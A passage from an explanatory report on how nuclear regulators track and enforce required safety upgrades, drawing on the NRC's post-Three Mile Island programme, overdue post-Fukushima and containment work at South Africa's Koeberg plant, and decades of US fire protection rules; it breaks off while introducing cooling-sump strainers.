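# Whether regulators enforce required safety upgrades to completion, and how completion can be tracked

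## What a required safety upgrade is and where it can stall

A required safety upgrade is a change to equipment, analysis or procedure that a regulator requires a licensee to make for safety. The licensee is the company permitted to operate a nuclear plant or other hazardous facility. The need for an upgrade arises after a facility opens, when an accident elsewhere, a new calculation or an inspection reveals a weakness that the designers missed. The regulator must then decide whether plants that are already running have to change.

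The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to one of the largest programmes of this kind. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve in one of the plant's two reactors stuck open while the control room instruments wrongly showed it shut. The operators did not know that the reactor was losing coolant and took steps that made matters worse, and part of the core melted. Stephen Burns, writing in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018) while a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that the NRC's staff sent licensees a consolidated plan of changes in 1980. The NRC then imposed the new requirements through licensing reviews, orders and changes to the regulations. More than fourteen years after the accident, the work was nearly done. The NRC's *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Plants* (1993) reports that 61 of 12,898 items were still open, where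 an item is one requirement applied to one reactor.

### Six stages and one pump

A required safety upgrade passes through six stages. Someone finds a hazard, the regulator issues a requirement, the regulator and the licensee agree on a plan and a date, the licensee does the work, someone else verifies it, and the regulator closes the item. This section uses a hypothetical plant to show how each stage can go wrong. The plant's two cooling pumps are in the same basement room, where a single flood would disable both, and the obvious remedy is a backup pump in a separate building.

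Work on an upgrade doesn't start until people agree that the flood is a real possibility. The licensee's engineers may calculate that water cannot reach the motors, and the regulator's engineers may doubt the calculation. Because there is no requirement yet, there is no deadline, and the argument can run for years. Even after people accept that a hazard is real, they may give others attention first. Under a programme the NRC adopted in 1989, its staff give each issue a priority of high, medium, low or "drop", partly by weighing the value of a remedy against its impact.

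Once the staff have worked out a remedy, the regulator has to decide who must adopt it. It can require the change at existing plants, which American regulators call a backfit, or only at plants it licenses later. If it chooses new plants only, the invented plant can lawfully keep both pumps in the basement permanently. The regulator may also request the backup pump instead of ordering it, a choice that matters mainly if the licensee later changes its mind.

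Suppose the regulator does issue an order. The licensee draws up a schedule, and the two sides agree on 31 December 2029. This is the original due date, and any later delay is measured from it. A requirement can stall at this stage even if no one refuses to comply. The licensee may say it cannot name a date until it has finished a flood study, or it may propose a date so distant that it could hardly miss it.

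The work itself then runs into ordinary engineering problems. The supplier may deliver late, or the licensee may miss the refuelling shutdown, the only time the pump can be connected. The NRC said its Three Mile Island items had slipped partly because refuelling outages were rescheduled and two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama were late to restart. Schedules from June 1989 had implied that 31 items would still be open in September 1993. Almost twice as many were open, although both the old and new schedules had every item closing by the end of 1997.

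Verification is a check by someone other than the licensee that the upgrade is in place and works. The NRC's definitions keep this apart from the work. An item counts as "implemented" when the licensee has completed the necessary activities, and as verified only when an NRC inspector has gone through a set list of checks and reported on them. The agency's figures for the country's 109 licensed reactors on 30 September 1993 show how far apart the two can be:

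| Group of items | Applicable | Implemented or closed | Open | Needing field verification | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island plan | 12,898 | 12,837 | 61 | 5,992 | 5,939 |
| Unresolved safety issues | 1,787 | 1,610 | 177 | 423 | 292 |
| Generic safety issues | 2,621 | 2,463 | 158 | 1,176 | 1,045 |
| Other actions at several plants, some voluntary | 7,517 | 6,576 | 941 | 776 | 589 |

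Only about a third of the 24,823 items required an inspection at the plant. Some of the others were engineering analyses, which headquarters staff reviewed on paper. The NRC had also removed 495 Three Mile Island items from the inspection list, mostly because first inspections had found nothing significant and it could not justify more. The agency also acknowledged that inspectors occasionally completed their checks before the licensee had finished all the work. At the invented plant, the pump might therefore sit installed for a year without ever having run on its emergency power supply, while the inspector makes more urgent visits.

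Closure is the regulator's recorded decision that the licensee has met the requirement. It can come late, as when a working pump stays on the open list because nobody has filed the inspection report. It can also come before the work is done, if an official accepts, without checking, a letter saying that the pump is in place. To prevent closures based only on the licensee's word, the NRC began to require a reference document from the licensee for every item reported complete and, where an item needed verification, the number and date of the inspection report.

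### What binds the licensee, and how a date can move

How strongly a regulator can enforce an upgrade depends on the legal form of the duty. The weakest form is the commitment, a written promise by the licensee to take a specific action. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2011 *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* describes commitments as "neither legally binding nor obligations of a license". The NRC can, however, make a commitment binding by escalating it. An order, called a directive in some countries, is a legally binding instruction to a named licensee. A licence condition is part of the licence, so breaking it breaches the licence. A general rule applies to every licensee of a given class.

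These forms grow in reach and permanence from the commitment to the general rule, but by far the largest difference in strength is between a commitment, which is only a promise, and the other forms. In an instruction to its staff, the NRC (2013) groups rules, orders and licence conditions as "obligations", which a licensee generally cannot change without the agency's prior approval. To change a licence condition, for instance, the licensee has to obtain a licence amendment. But it can revise a commitment under its own procedures, following guidance that the nuclear industry wrote and the NRC accepted, and report the change when that guidance requires it. If the licensee of the invented plant had merely promised the pump, the NRC's project manager would consult technical colleagues about a later date and could then acknowledge it by telephone, with a note to the file.

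The NRC's staff argue that commitments add flexibility and keep information moving between the agency and licensees, and that these advantages usually outweigh the lack of legal force. That is a fair argument for minor matters, as long as officials correctly distinguish them from major ones. The inspector general found in 2011 that people across the agency understood the term "commitment" differently, and that staff may have accepted commitments where a binding requirement was necessary. Under the 2013 instruction, staff may not base an approval on a commitment. If the approval depends on the promised action, they must make that action an obligation or write it into one of the plant's mandatory licensing documents.

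The NRC relies on audits to check licensees' promises that have not been made legally binding. It audits a sample of these promises at each plant every three years, and estimates that each audit takes roughly 60 hours, including travel. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that these audits establish whether the licensee had made the promised change to the plant, its procedures or its documents, which suggests that earlier audits had not always done so.

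The regulator can also lawfully change a binding duty. It may grant an extension, which sets a later due date for the same requirement, or an exemption, which releases the licensee from all or part of the requirement. It may accept an interim measure, which is a temporary safeguard used until the upgrade is finished. At the invented plant, this could be a portable pump with a trained crew on every shift. Or it may amend the rule, which changes the duty for every licensee without any of them having to ask.

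### Four outcomes under one word

Four hypothetical plants receive the same order to install a backup pump by the end of 2029. Ashby finishes on time, with its pump running in November 2029. Birch finishes late, in 2034, after two extensions. At Coombe, the regulator weakens the requirement by accepting a portable pump on a trailer, then closes the item. Dene still has no pump in 2034, so its item remains open and a crew stands by as an interim measure. All four licensees may be in full legal compliance throughout.

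Official totals tend to merge these outcomes. More than 99 per cent of the Three Mile Island items were "completed or closed" by September 1993, but that figure does not show how many met their original due dates. It includes items at plants whose builders had put the fix into the design before licensing, so there was no old system to upgrade. It also includes 396 items that the NRC classed as superseded because, in its view, other items or other regulatory means had effectively dealt with them. The agency may well have been right, since a superseded requirement is not necessarily replaced by a weaker one. A reader needs more than the total to tell which plants resemble Ashby and which resemble Coombe.

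Dene is officially compliant without the pump because compliance means meeting the duties in force today. Once the regulator has moved the date or accepted a substitute, Dene no longer has to have the pump by the end of 2029. Similarly, the NRC said it let plants run with unfinished items only after making sure that compensatory measures were sufficient, or after determining that operation posed no undue risk to the public.

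There is a good case for letting a plant run on interim measures while an upgrade is late. A trained crew with a portable pump may supply much of the protection, and shutting a plant over one late delivery could be out of proportion to the danger. But interim measures often depend on people doing the right thing under stress, which may be the weakness the permanent equipment was meant to remove, and they become harder to justify as the years pass. The body that grants a delay also judges whether it is harmless. In 1993, for example, the NRC concluded that slipped schedules in its own programme posed no threat to public health and safety.

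### Licences that expire and licences that do not

The type of licence determines when a regulator considers an unfinished upgrade as part of a larger decision. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Legal Frameworks for Long-Term Operation of Nuclear Power Reactors* (2019), an intergovernmental survey, reports how 20 countries described their reactor licensing. Twelve issue a first licence for a fixed term, most often 10, 30 or 40 years, and the other eight issue one with no end date. All twelve require the licensee to get a specific authorisation, usually called licence renewal, to continue after the term ends, while none of the eight requires one.

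Countries with open-ended licences rely on continuous oversight and periodic safety reviews. These reviews reassess the whole plant, usually every ten years, and cover ageing, operating experience and technical developments. They can lead to new safety requirements, changed licence conditions or an order to stop operating. A plant with an open-ended licence keeps running unless the regulator intervenes, whereas a plant whose licence is about to expire needs the regulator's approval to continue, which gives the regulator an opportunity to insist on overdue work.

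The contrast is only partial. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that some countries combine a periodic review with a review specifically for long-term operation, and that many can impose new requirements during a periodic review or, in some cases, at any time. The length of the renewal term also matters, because longer terms would mean fewer renewal decisions at which the NRC could raise an unfinished upgrade. American renewals have run for 20 years, and in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to lengthen them as part of a wide revision of its licensing rules. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) listed licence durations among the subjects agency staff discussed at a public meeting that August.

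### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most people hear about required upgrades through a disaster or a scandal, and those cases are a biased sample. Plants become famous because something went wrong there, so famous plants will have many unfinished upgrades whatever the general rate is. Browns Ferry, well known since a serious fire in 1975, is an example. In September 1993 its Units 1 and 3, which were still waiting to restart, had 34 of their 220 Three Mile Island items open, or 15 per cent, while the country's other 107 reactors had 27 open out of 12,678, about 0.2 per cent. Generalising from Browns Ferry would have overstated the share of items still open elsewhere about seventyfold.

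The history of a single plant is the best source for learning how a required upgrade stalls. It can show who asked for an extension, what reason they gave and what the regulator knew at the time, but not how often this happens. Regulatory records that follow one requirement across many plants for decades give a better idea of frequency, and they also show whether the requirement itself changed. But regulators keep the longest files on the most troublesome requirements, so these records are not a representative sample.

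Comparing countries after the same accident holds the hazard roughly constant while the law varies, but few countries can be compared, and they differ in many ways besides their laws. Licensing documents and audits show what a regulator demanded and sometimes whether it checked. They are weaker evidence of the equipment's condition because much of the paperwork comes from the licensee.

Completion counts cover every facility, so they avoid the bias of studying only famous cases. But they give a missing label the same weight as a missing pump, and facilities can drop out of them. When San Onofre 1 in California and Trojan in Oregon shut down permanently, the NRC removed them from its tables, along with any work they had left undone. Models and field experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of a single change, such as a larger fine or a more likely inspection. However, a model's results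 depend on its assumptions about what the licensee wants, and experimental results from small firms facing modest penalties may not apply to a nuclear operator negotiating over a single very expensive upgrade.

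## Koeberg in South Africa, one plant followed over time

Koeberg, on the coast 25 kilometres north of Cape Town, is Africa's only nuclear power station. Eskom, the state-owned electricity company, holds its licence from the National Nuclear Regulator, which also inspects the plant. According to Eskom (2025), the original safety studies assumed a working life of 40 years, which Unit 1 reached in July 2024 and Unit 2 in November 2025. The regulator therefore had to make two renewal decisions within sixteen months, and Eskom had unfinished upgrades both times.

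### The tanks and the pipework

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Regulators around the world then asked whether their own plants could survive a similar disaster. At Koeberg, two upgrades known as the "hardened water" modifications are meant for that kind of emergency. Modification 12008 consists of two new tanks with enough water to cool the plant in an accident more severe than its designers assumed. Modification 12004 consists of two pipelines to carry water from those tanks and an existing reservoir to the equipment that needs it. Eskom's *Background Info* on the project gives their purpose as cooling the reactor cores and topping up the spent fuel pools if an extreme earthquake or flood removes the plant's power or its normal cooling water.

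*Safety Case for Long-Term Operation of Koeberg Nuclear Power Station* (Mashele, 2023) gave Eskom's dates for the work. The tanks were due in January 2025, and the pipework that crews could build with the reactors running was due in October 2025. Connections that required a shutdown were scheduled for a long outage at each unit, in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear when Eskom first proposed either upgrade or whether it had set earlier dates, so measuring from these dates may understate the delay.

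Eskom knew by March 2024 that it might miss the deadlines. Its progress report to the regulator that month, *Long Term Operation Status Report* (Hendricks, 2024), marked both upgrades "At Risk" ten months before the tanks were due. Eskom had not yet placed the installation contract, and it did not plan to submit its safety case for installing the mechanical parts until August, which left five months for the regulator's review and the installation.

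Eskom was installing another upgrade on the same list, new shutdown seals for Unit 2's main coolant pumps, one refuelling outage ahead of schedule. The seals go into existing pumps, and Eskom had the parts on site by October 2023. The tanks, however, were a construction project that needed separate approvals for the civil design, the mechanical design and the installation. That difference probably explains more of the tanks' delay than any general unwillingness to do the work.

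### Two missed dates and a renewal in between

The regulator extended Unit 1's licence to July 2044 and issued a directive under one of the licence's conditions. The Southern African Faith Communities' Environment Institute (SAFCEI), a non-profit that campaigned against extending Koeberg's life, quotes the directive in its submission on Unit 2. The quoted text made Unit 1's extended operation subject to the commitments in the safety case, "with the timeframes specified" there, so Eskom's promises on the tanks and pipework became binding.

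The dates were still Eskom's own. A regulator has good reason to adopt a licensee's dates, since the licensee can hardly complain later that they were impossible. But Eskom had warned the regulator months earlier that it might not meet them. A later date, with a temporary water supply in the meantime, might have been more realistic, though it would also have rewarded Eskom for falling behind.

Eskom missed both dates. The National Nuclear Regulator (2025) confirmed this on 17 December 2025 in a letter replying to SAFCEI's enquiry about Koeberg's overdue work. The regulator had issued an enforcement directive over the tanks on 18 March 2025 and another over the pipework on 15 December 2025. Each directive came about six and a half weeks after the end of the month in which the work was due, so the second seems more likely to have been routine than prompted by SAFCEI's enquiry thirteen days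 earlier.

Between the two directives, and only days before Unit 2's old licence was to expire on 9 November 2025, the regulator approved another 20 years of operation (World Nuclear News, *Koeberg unit 2 approved for extended operation*). The tanks were by then about nine months late. Before the decision, SAFCEI had argued that missing the deadline breached a licence condition, and that the regulations required Eskom to show it was complying with its existing duties.

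In the December letter, the regulator answered that it had based its renewal decision on the safety case. The safety case had always put the tanks among the work to be finished after renewal, so their absence in November 2025 did not by itself undermine the argument for running the plant. Closing a large reactor because it lacked protection against a very rare event would also have been severe. However, the regulator let a date with real consequences for Eskom pass while a binding requirement was overdue, and the next such date for Unit 2 may be twenty years away.

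In its letter, the regulator named no penalty for either miss. It described inspections and follow-up, and promised "further regulatory measures" on the pipework if Eskom did not comply. It is unclear whether any penalty followed, or what state the two upgrades were in in October 2026. A directive that repeats an existing binding duty adds pressure only if the licensee expects something worse to follow. According to allAfrica's *Eskom Confirms No Radiation Leak At Koeberg Unit 2* (2026), Unit 2 has been shut since April 2026 and is due back in November. Eskom had planned to finish that unit's pipe connections during this outage, so the restart will be a good time to check whether they are done.

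### Which dates bind

SAFCEI's *Koeberg modifications* (2025), the enquiry of 2 December, also listed five smaller items due in November and December 2025. Four were updates to the plant's probabilistic safety assessment, a calculation of how likely different accidents are, including those caused by internal flooding. The fifth was a better method for estimating radioactive discharges and the public's exposure to them.

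The regulator replied that Eskom would finish these five items by August 2029. The items' earlier dates came from the implementation plan that Eskom wrote after its latest periodic safety review, and the regulator called those dates "internal project management schedules". It counted only dates under its own directive as regulatory due dates. On this view, Eskom could delay the five items by more than three and a half years without an extension, because they had no regulatory due date.

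The directive, as SAFCEI quotes it, does not seem to support this distinction. Its second clause requires Eskom to carry out the planned safety improvements "with the timeframes as identified" in the same implementation plan. The first clause makes safety case tables binding, and one of them refers to the plan for completion dates. If the quotation is accurate, the regulator had made the plan's dates conditions of Unit 1's extended operation and later described them as internal. The quoted directive names Revision 2 of the plan, and there is also a Revision 3, so the regulator may have accepted new dates, but it did not give that explanation in its letter.

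Eskom's *KNPS 3rd Periodic Safety Review Global Assessment and Integrated Implementation Plan Report* (2025) ranks improvements partly by whether they relate to the regulator's requirements or only to international benchmarks. Treating the dates as a matter for Eskom alone would be reasonable for benchmark items but is much harder to defend for work that brings the plant into line with a requirement.

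The regulator also argued more broadly that improvements from a periodic safety review should be finished within ten years, the interval between reviews, and that the directive ensures Eskom completes them before the next one. August 2029 falls within that period, since the last review dates from 2022. The argument is somewhat reasonable, because a review produces a long list of work, engineers are scarce, and some analyses need the results of others. A fixed final deadline lets the licensee do the most important items first.

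But a ten-year limit is a poor substitute for individual dates, because it gives the regulator no formal point at which to object until the decade is nearly over. By then, a large backlog may be impossible to clear. If the next review falls in 2032, Unit 1 will be about eight years into its twenty-year extension. Updated risk calculations are also supposed to inform decisions about the plant, so they lose most of their value if they are finished just before the next review. The regulator didn't rely on the ten-year limit for the tanks and pipework, for which it enforced dates in 2025.

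Some other items on SAFCEI's list did have binding deadlines at the end of December 2025. They included a test of how well the emergency plan would work, a probabilistic assessment of earthquake risk, and accelerated ageing tests on the rubber bearings that support the reactor buildings. One item required Eskom to show that the bearings had enough margin for the seismic demands from the post-Fukushima reassessment. The regulator declined to judge any of these items until the deadline had passed and its own staff had reviewed the results, which is a sound safeguard against closing items early.

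There had been warning signs here too. In an April 2025 update quoted by SAFCEI, Eskom reported that it had closed 46 of 139 activities and that work was generally "progressing well". But it was still placing the contracts for the emergency plan assessment and the bearing tests, and it warned that a delay to the earthquake study could hold up the technical basis of the emergency plan. In November 2025, Eskom submitted documents on another item, the testing of electrical cables. It is unclear what the regulator decided about the December items.

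### The containment buildings

A longer-running dispute concerns the concrete buildings around the reactors, which must hold in radioactive material after an accident. Steel bars reinforce the concrete, and steel cables called tendons, stretched tight inside ducts, squeeze the walls so that they can resist pressure from within. Chloride, which is plentiful in sea air, has entered the concrete and broken down the thin film that normally protects the steel. The steel then rusts. Rust takes up more room than steel, so it cracks the concrete and lets in more chloride.

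In 2015 an expert panel appointed by Eskom found Unit 2's building in "an advanced state of corrosion propagation". The panel could not reliably estimate how long the buildings would go on meeting their design requirements, and it called for a long-term repair as soon as possible. Eskom had told the panel that corrosion of the tendons would probably end the buildings' working life. In a 2022 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty, the regulator described most of the damage as superficial but advised cathodic protection for both buildings.

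Rusting is an electrical process. At some points on the steel, called anodes, iron atoms give up electrons and dissolve. The electrons travel through the metal to other points, called cathodes, where oxygen and water take them up. Impressed current cathodic protection supplies the steel with electrons from outside. Installers place durable anodes in the concrete and connect them to the positive side of a direct-current supply, with the steel on the negative side. A small current flows through the damp concrete and makes all of the protected steel a cathode, so the iron largely stops dissolving. Too much current can produce hydrogen, which makes high-strength steel brittle, so the system needs particularly careful design in a building held together by tensioned cables.

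Eskom had meanwhile been patching the concrete. Its engineers acknowledged that the patches covered only about 11 per cent of the surface and that the steel next to them would corrode faster. The permanent repair kept moving further away, as Eskom's documents and those quoted by SAFCEI show:

| When stated | Where | Completion of cathodic protection |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Eskom's periodic review plan | 30 June 2024, before extended operation |
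| 2022 | Regulator's treaty report | Before 2024 |
| October 2023 | Eskom's safety case | 2025, after extended operation begins |
| March 2024 | Eskom's progress report | 2025, "On Track" |
| April 2025 | Eskom's public update | No credible date until the regulator approves the design and Eskom places a contract |
| July 2025 | Eskom's containment analysis | After the leak tests, with Unit 2's due in 2026 |

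The "On Track" label is hard to trust here. In October 2023 Eskom described the trial version of the system as complete. Five months later it had completed only the trial version's design, which was awaiting approval, yet it still reported the project as on schedule. The 2025 date was also in one of the tables that the directive made binding, so Eskom appears to have missed a third binding date. It is unclear whether the regulator extended that date or took enforcement action.

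The most important change was that work first needed before renewal could later be done after it. Eskom's *Evolution of the LTO Safety Case* (2024) reproduces an initially redacted passage promising that cathodic protection and another leak test "will be completed before LTO" (long-term operation). Eskom later maintained that the protection was "only required during the period of LTO". SAFCEI (2025) accepted that the regulator had not made cathodic protection a precondition for renewal, but argued that it should have.

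SAFCEI's other main complaint was that nobody could be sure of Unit 2's condition. Instruments in the walls and dome are meant to measure how the structure moves and strains, but many have failed. Eskom's analysts found no usable strain readings for Unit 2's dome and relied partly on readings from Unit 1. When the regulator renewed Unit 1's licence, it concluded that the safety of Unit 2's containment was "not fully demonstrated" for the extended period. Eskom then produced a new analysis and began adding external sensors as an interim measure, with full restoration of the monitoring system planned for 2028 and 2029. SAFCEI called the slow progress in restoring it "a profound dereliction of duty". International Atomic Energy Agency experts who visited in September 2024 were more favourable about the plant's preparations in general, and their team leader found that Koeberg was addressing the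 recommendations of a 2022 review.

A leak test could settle part of the argument. Engineers seal the building, raise the pressure inside and measure how much air escapes. Unit 2's previous test was in late 2015, and Eskom's engineers recommended in 2022 that the next one take place before the reactor turned 40. Eskom instead scheduled it for 2026, after the renewal decision. The Citizen's *Koeberg Unit 2 passes critical nuclear safety test* reports that the unit passed during the 2026 outage and that an outside utility, which Eskom did not name, analysed the results.

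The pass is good evidence that the building is leak-tight now, and it weakens SAFCEI's suggestion that a test might reveal serious hidden damage. But the tendons could still corrode, and the instruments are still missing. SAFCEI's objection to the order of events also still applies. If Unit 2 had failed, the regulator would have found out after granting twenty more years of operation, when requiring a repair would have meant keeping a licensed reactor shut.

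### How far one plant can be a guide

Koeberg's documents show that the tanks were not built on time, despite a binding date and a formal enforcement response. We can't tell from them whether a fine or a refusal to renew would have worked better, because nobody can observe the same plant under a stricter regulator.

The record is also incomplete and potentially biased. Much of the containment evidence comes from passages that SAFCEI chose to support its case against renewal, although these often quote Eskom or the regulator. The progress reports come from Eskom, which wanted the extension. The clearest account of the missed dates exists because SAFCEI wrote to ask for one. A plant without such a persistent critic could have just as many overdue upgrades but far less evidence of them.

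## Fire protection and cooling strainers, two American requirements followed for decades

Koeberg's overdue tanks involve one plant over a few years, while two NRC requirements apply to dozens of reactors and have much longer records. The first is meant to stop a fire from disabling a reactor's safety equipment, and it goes back to the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. The second is meant to stop debris from blocking the pumps that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks, a hazard the NRC first listed in 1979.

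### How one fire disabled so much at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame set fire to electrical cables. The fire started directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016). Dave Lochbaum wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. The fire burned for seven hours.

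A reactor has duplicate safety systems so that a backup can take over when one fails. At Browns Ferry, the cables for the main systems and their backups ran close enough together for one fire to reach both. Lochbaum recounts that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them, and that the operators could not monitor Unit 1 normally. The NRC later said that the accident focused attention on fire as a "common mode" cause, meaning a single event that disables several safety systems at once.

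The rules of the time did not account for this. Regulators generally accepted a plant's fire protection if it met National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standards and satisfied a major fire insurer. But insurers were mainly concerned with the people in the building and the value of the property, and the NRC concluded that they had not considered nuclear safety enough.

### Appendix R and its exemptions

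The NRC issued guidance in 1976 and a binding rule, known as Appendix R, in November 1980. The rule covers reactors that were operating before 1979, and newer reactors have similar conditions in their licences. Each plant must keep one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown free from fire damage. Where the main set and its backup are in the same area, the licensee can comply in one of three ways:

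- separate them by more than 20 feet (about 6 metres), with nothing combustible in between, and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system
- put a barrier between them that has withstood a three-hour fire in a laboratory test
- enclose one set in a barrier rated for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression.

If none of these is workable, the plant needs an alternative means of shutting down that the same fire cannot disable.

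These distances are much harder to meet in a finished building full of cables than in a design on paper. The NRC therefore granted exemptions to licensees that could show equivalent safety by other means, about 900 of them by 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) attributes the difficulty to differences in plant design and to changes in the NRC's own guidance. An exemption isn't necessarily a lapse in safety, since the NRC had recognised from the start that strict compliance would add little protection at some older plants. But with so many exemptions, nobody could tell from the rule how a particular reactor was protected.

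Many exemptions allowed "operator manual actions", in which a worker leaves the control room to stop a pump, turn a valve or do a similar task by hand because the cables that control the equipment are damaged. The number of exemptions understates how much plants came to rely on these actions. At one site GAO visited, 15 exemptions covered 584 manual actions. At another, workers would have to complete more than 20 actions within 25 minutes of a fire.

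Plants also used manual actions that the NRC had never formally approved. NRC inspectors began finding these after regular fire inspections started in 2000. Some licensees said that NRC officials had approved the actions orally. Others had copied actions that the NRC had approved in similar situations. Some inspectors had not objected to the practice because they thought it was safe. The NRC's official position was that unapproved actions had been violations since the rule took effect in 1981.

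In March 2005 the NRC proposed to legalise manual actions at plants that had automatic fire detection and suppression. The industry objected to the cost, and the NRC withdrew the proposal a year later. Officials at one reactor had put the cost of this and other proposed rules at up to $12 million. In June 2006 the NRC gave licensees until March 2009 to obtain exemptions or change their plants, so they could meet the deadline without installing anything. Staff at most of the sites GAO visited planned to apply for exemptions or move to a newer set of fire rules, because physical changes would take more resources.

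### Failed barriers and fire patrols

Many licensees had tried to comply by covering cables with fire-resistant material, or fire wrap. One of the most common wraps, Thermo-Lag, passed its manufacturer's tests but failed new ones in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and its licensees had accepted test results that later turned out to be falsified.

The NRC asked licensees to take interim measures and plan a permanent solution. The usual interim measure was a fire watch, in which workers patrol an area at set times or guard it continuously. A patrol is a weak replacement for a barrier because someone who passes once an hour may not discover a fire until it has burned for nearly an hour, which is as long as many of the barriers were supposed to last. Most of the plants that relied on manual actions also adopted them after Thermo-Lag failed.

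The NRC dealt with Hemyc, another common wrap, in a similar way but more slowly. It ran small-scale tests on several materials in 1993, and about a third of the assemblies performed unacceptably. It considered the results for Hemyc inconclusive, although its inspector general later said that Hemyc had failed. The NRC did not begin full-scale tests until 2001. It discussed the failures with licensees in 2005 and told them in 2006 that plants using Hemyc might be breaching their licences. In January 2008 the inspector general reported that several wraps that had failed tests were still in place around the country, and that the NRC had no current record of where they were.

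The NRC expected prompt repairs but set no limit on how long a plant could rely on a fire watch. Under its guidance from 1997 onward, it would consider enforcement if a licensee missed the first available opportunity for a repair without a good reason. One plant nevertheless used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers.

GAO's auditors gathered these examples between September 2007 and June 2008. They visited 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites, which had 20 of its 104 reactors, interviewed plant managers and NRC inspectors, and examined records of fires and safeguards. They chose sites that differed in age, location, reactor type and safety performance, which was a good way to find different kinds of problems. Because the sample was not random, the results cannot show how common each problem was.

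The NRC could not have supplied that figure either, because it had no central record of manual actions or long-running interim measures and had stopped tracking exemptions in 2001. Resident inspectors knew what was in place at their own plants, but headquarters rarely reviewed that information. GAO recommended a central database, a time limit on interim measures, proper tests of fire wraps and a date for guidance on short circuits. The agency called the audit accurate but did not at first respond to the recommendations. In December 2008 its chairman, Klein (2008), told Congress that staff were acting on all four.

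When fire damages a cable, the resulting short circuit can start a pump or open a valve that should stay shut. The NRC had approved plans that assumed such faults would happen one at a time. In the late 1990s, licensees began identifying cases in which several could happen at once, and in 1998 the agency stopped taking enforcement action on the issue. It also suspended that part of its inspections from 2000 to 2005. Industry tests in 2001 showed that simultaneous faults could be fairly likely in some fires, but the industry argued that the tests represented worst cases. Ten years after suspending enforcement, the NRC still had no agreed method for dealing with the problem.

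### A second set of rules

In 2004 the NRC gave licensees the option of a different approach, based on a standard called NFPA 805. A licensee that chooses it models how fires could start and spread in each part of the plant and estimates how likely they are to lead to reactor damage. It can then concentrate on the most dangerous areas and justify less protection elsewhere. One site with two reactors expected to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions this way. To encourage licensees to switch, the NRC offered each one three years of enforcement discretion, meaning it would generally not penalise existing fire protection violations while the licensee prepared its application.

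By May 2008, licensees had said they would switch 46 reactors. The NRC expected 22 of these, besides the pilot plants, to apply by March 2009. According to the NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status* (2017), however, the earliest application from outside the pilot programme was in July 2011. Approval then took from two years at Cooper in Nebraska to more than four and a half at Waterford in Louisiana. Browns Ferry got its approval in October 2015, forty years after its fire. Hatch in Georgia was not due to apply until April 2018.

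The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, says that all the plants that applied have completed the transition, including 43 reactors that are still operating. The 2017 list covered 46 reactors. The other three appear to be Fort Calhoun, which had already closed in October 2016, and Duane Arnold and Palisades, which closed later. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts about 95 reactors in the national fleet, so slightly more than half remain under the older rules and any exemptions they hold.

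| Fire protection requirement | Original date | Extensions and other relief | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect one set of shutdown equipment (Appendix R) | Issued November 1980, in force 1981 | About 900 exemptions by 2001 | No overall completion date |
| Eliminate or legalise unapproved manual actions | 1981, in the NRC's view | In June 2006, extended to March 2009 | Plant by plant, often through an exemption or the switch to NFPA 805 |
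| Correct failed fire wraps | Early 1990s for Thermo-Lag, 2006 for Hemyc | Interim measures with no time limit | Unfinished in January 2008 |
| Switch to NFPA 805 (voluntary) | 22 applications due by March 2009 | First non-pilot application in July 2011 | First approval June 2010, all transitions complete by the May 2026 report |

The NRC's main defence of this record is that no fire since 1975 has threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. Licensees reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and the NRC judged all of them to be of limited safety significance. GAO found that judgement consistent with the records it reviewed. This is good evidence that plants handle ordinary fires well, but weaker evidence about severe ones. Those 13 years amount to roughly 1,350 reactor-years of operation, too few to learn much about an accident expected once in several thousand reactor-years. Experts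 told GAO that the shortage of serious fires also made the NFPA 805 risk estimates uncertain.

Beyond Nuclear, an American anti-nuclear group, accused the NRC in 2008 of ignoring apparently wilful violations. In 2015 it argued that reactors were stuck between two sets of rules and fully complied with neither. Transitions completed since then have resolved much of the second complaint, and a plant with a valid exemption is legally compliant. But the group was right that the NRC had tolerated known violations for years.

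Technical uncertainty explains only some of the delay. Before the 2001 tests, engineers had good reason to be unsure whether several short circuits would occur together. The NFPA 805 analyses were also new, and licensees reasonably waited for the pilot results before spending millions of dollars on their own. The delay over fire wraps is harder to excuse. A furnace test can show whether a wrap lasts an hour, and Hemyc's results were in doubt by 1993, so the NRC could have ordered a full-scale test much sooner than it did. Uncertainty doesn't explain the delay over the faulty seals, because the plant's staff knew what was wrong and how to fix it.

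### How debris can stop the cooling pumps

The second requirement concerns pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the United States. If a large pipe breaks in one of these reactors, emergency pumps inject fresh water from a tank to keep the fuel cool. When the tank runs low, the pumps switch to the water that has spilled from the break and collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. They must then recirculate that water for as long as the fuel needs cooling.

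The escaping jet of steam and water would also tear insulation and paint off nearby surfaces. Some of this debris would wash into the sump and build up on the strainers that protect the pumps. As a strainer clogs, the water pressure at the pump's inlet drops. If it drops too far, vapour bubbles form in the water and the pump can fail. Finer fibres may pass through the strainer and lodge between the fuel rods, where they can block the flow of cooling water.

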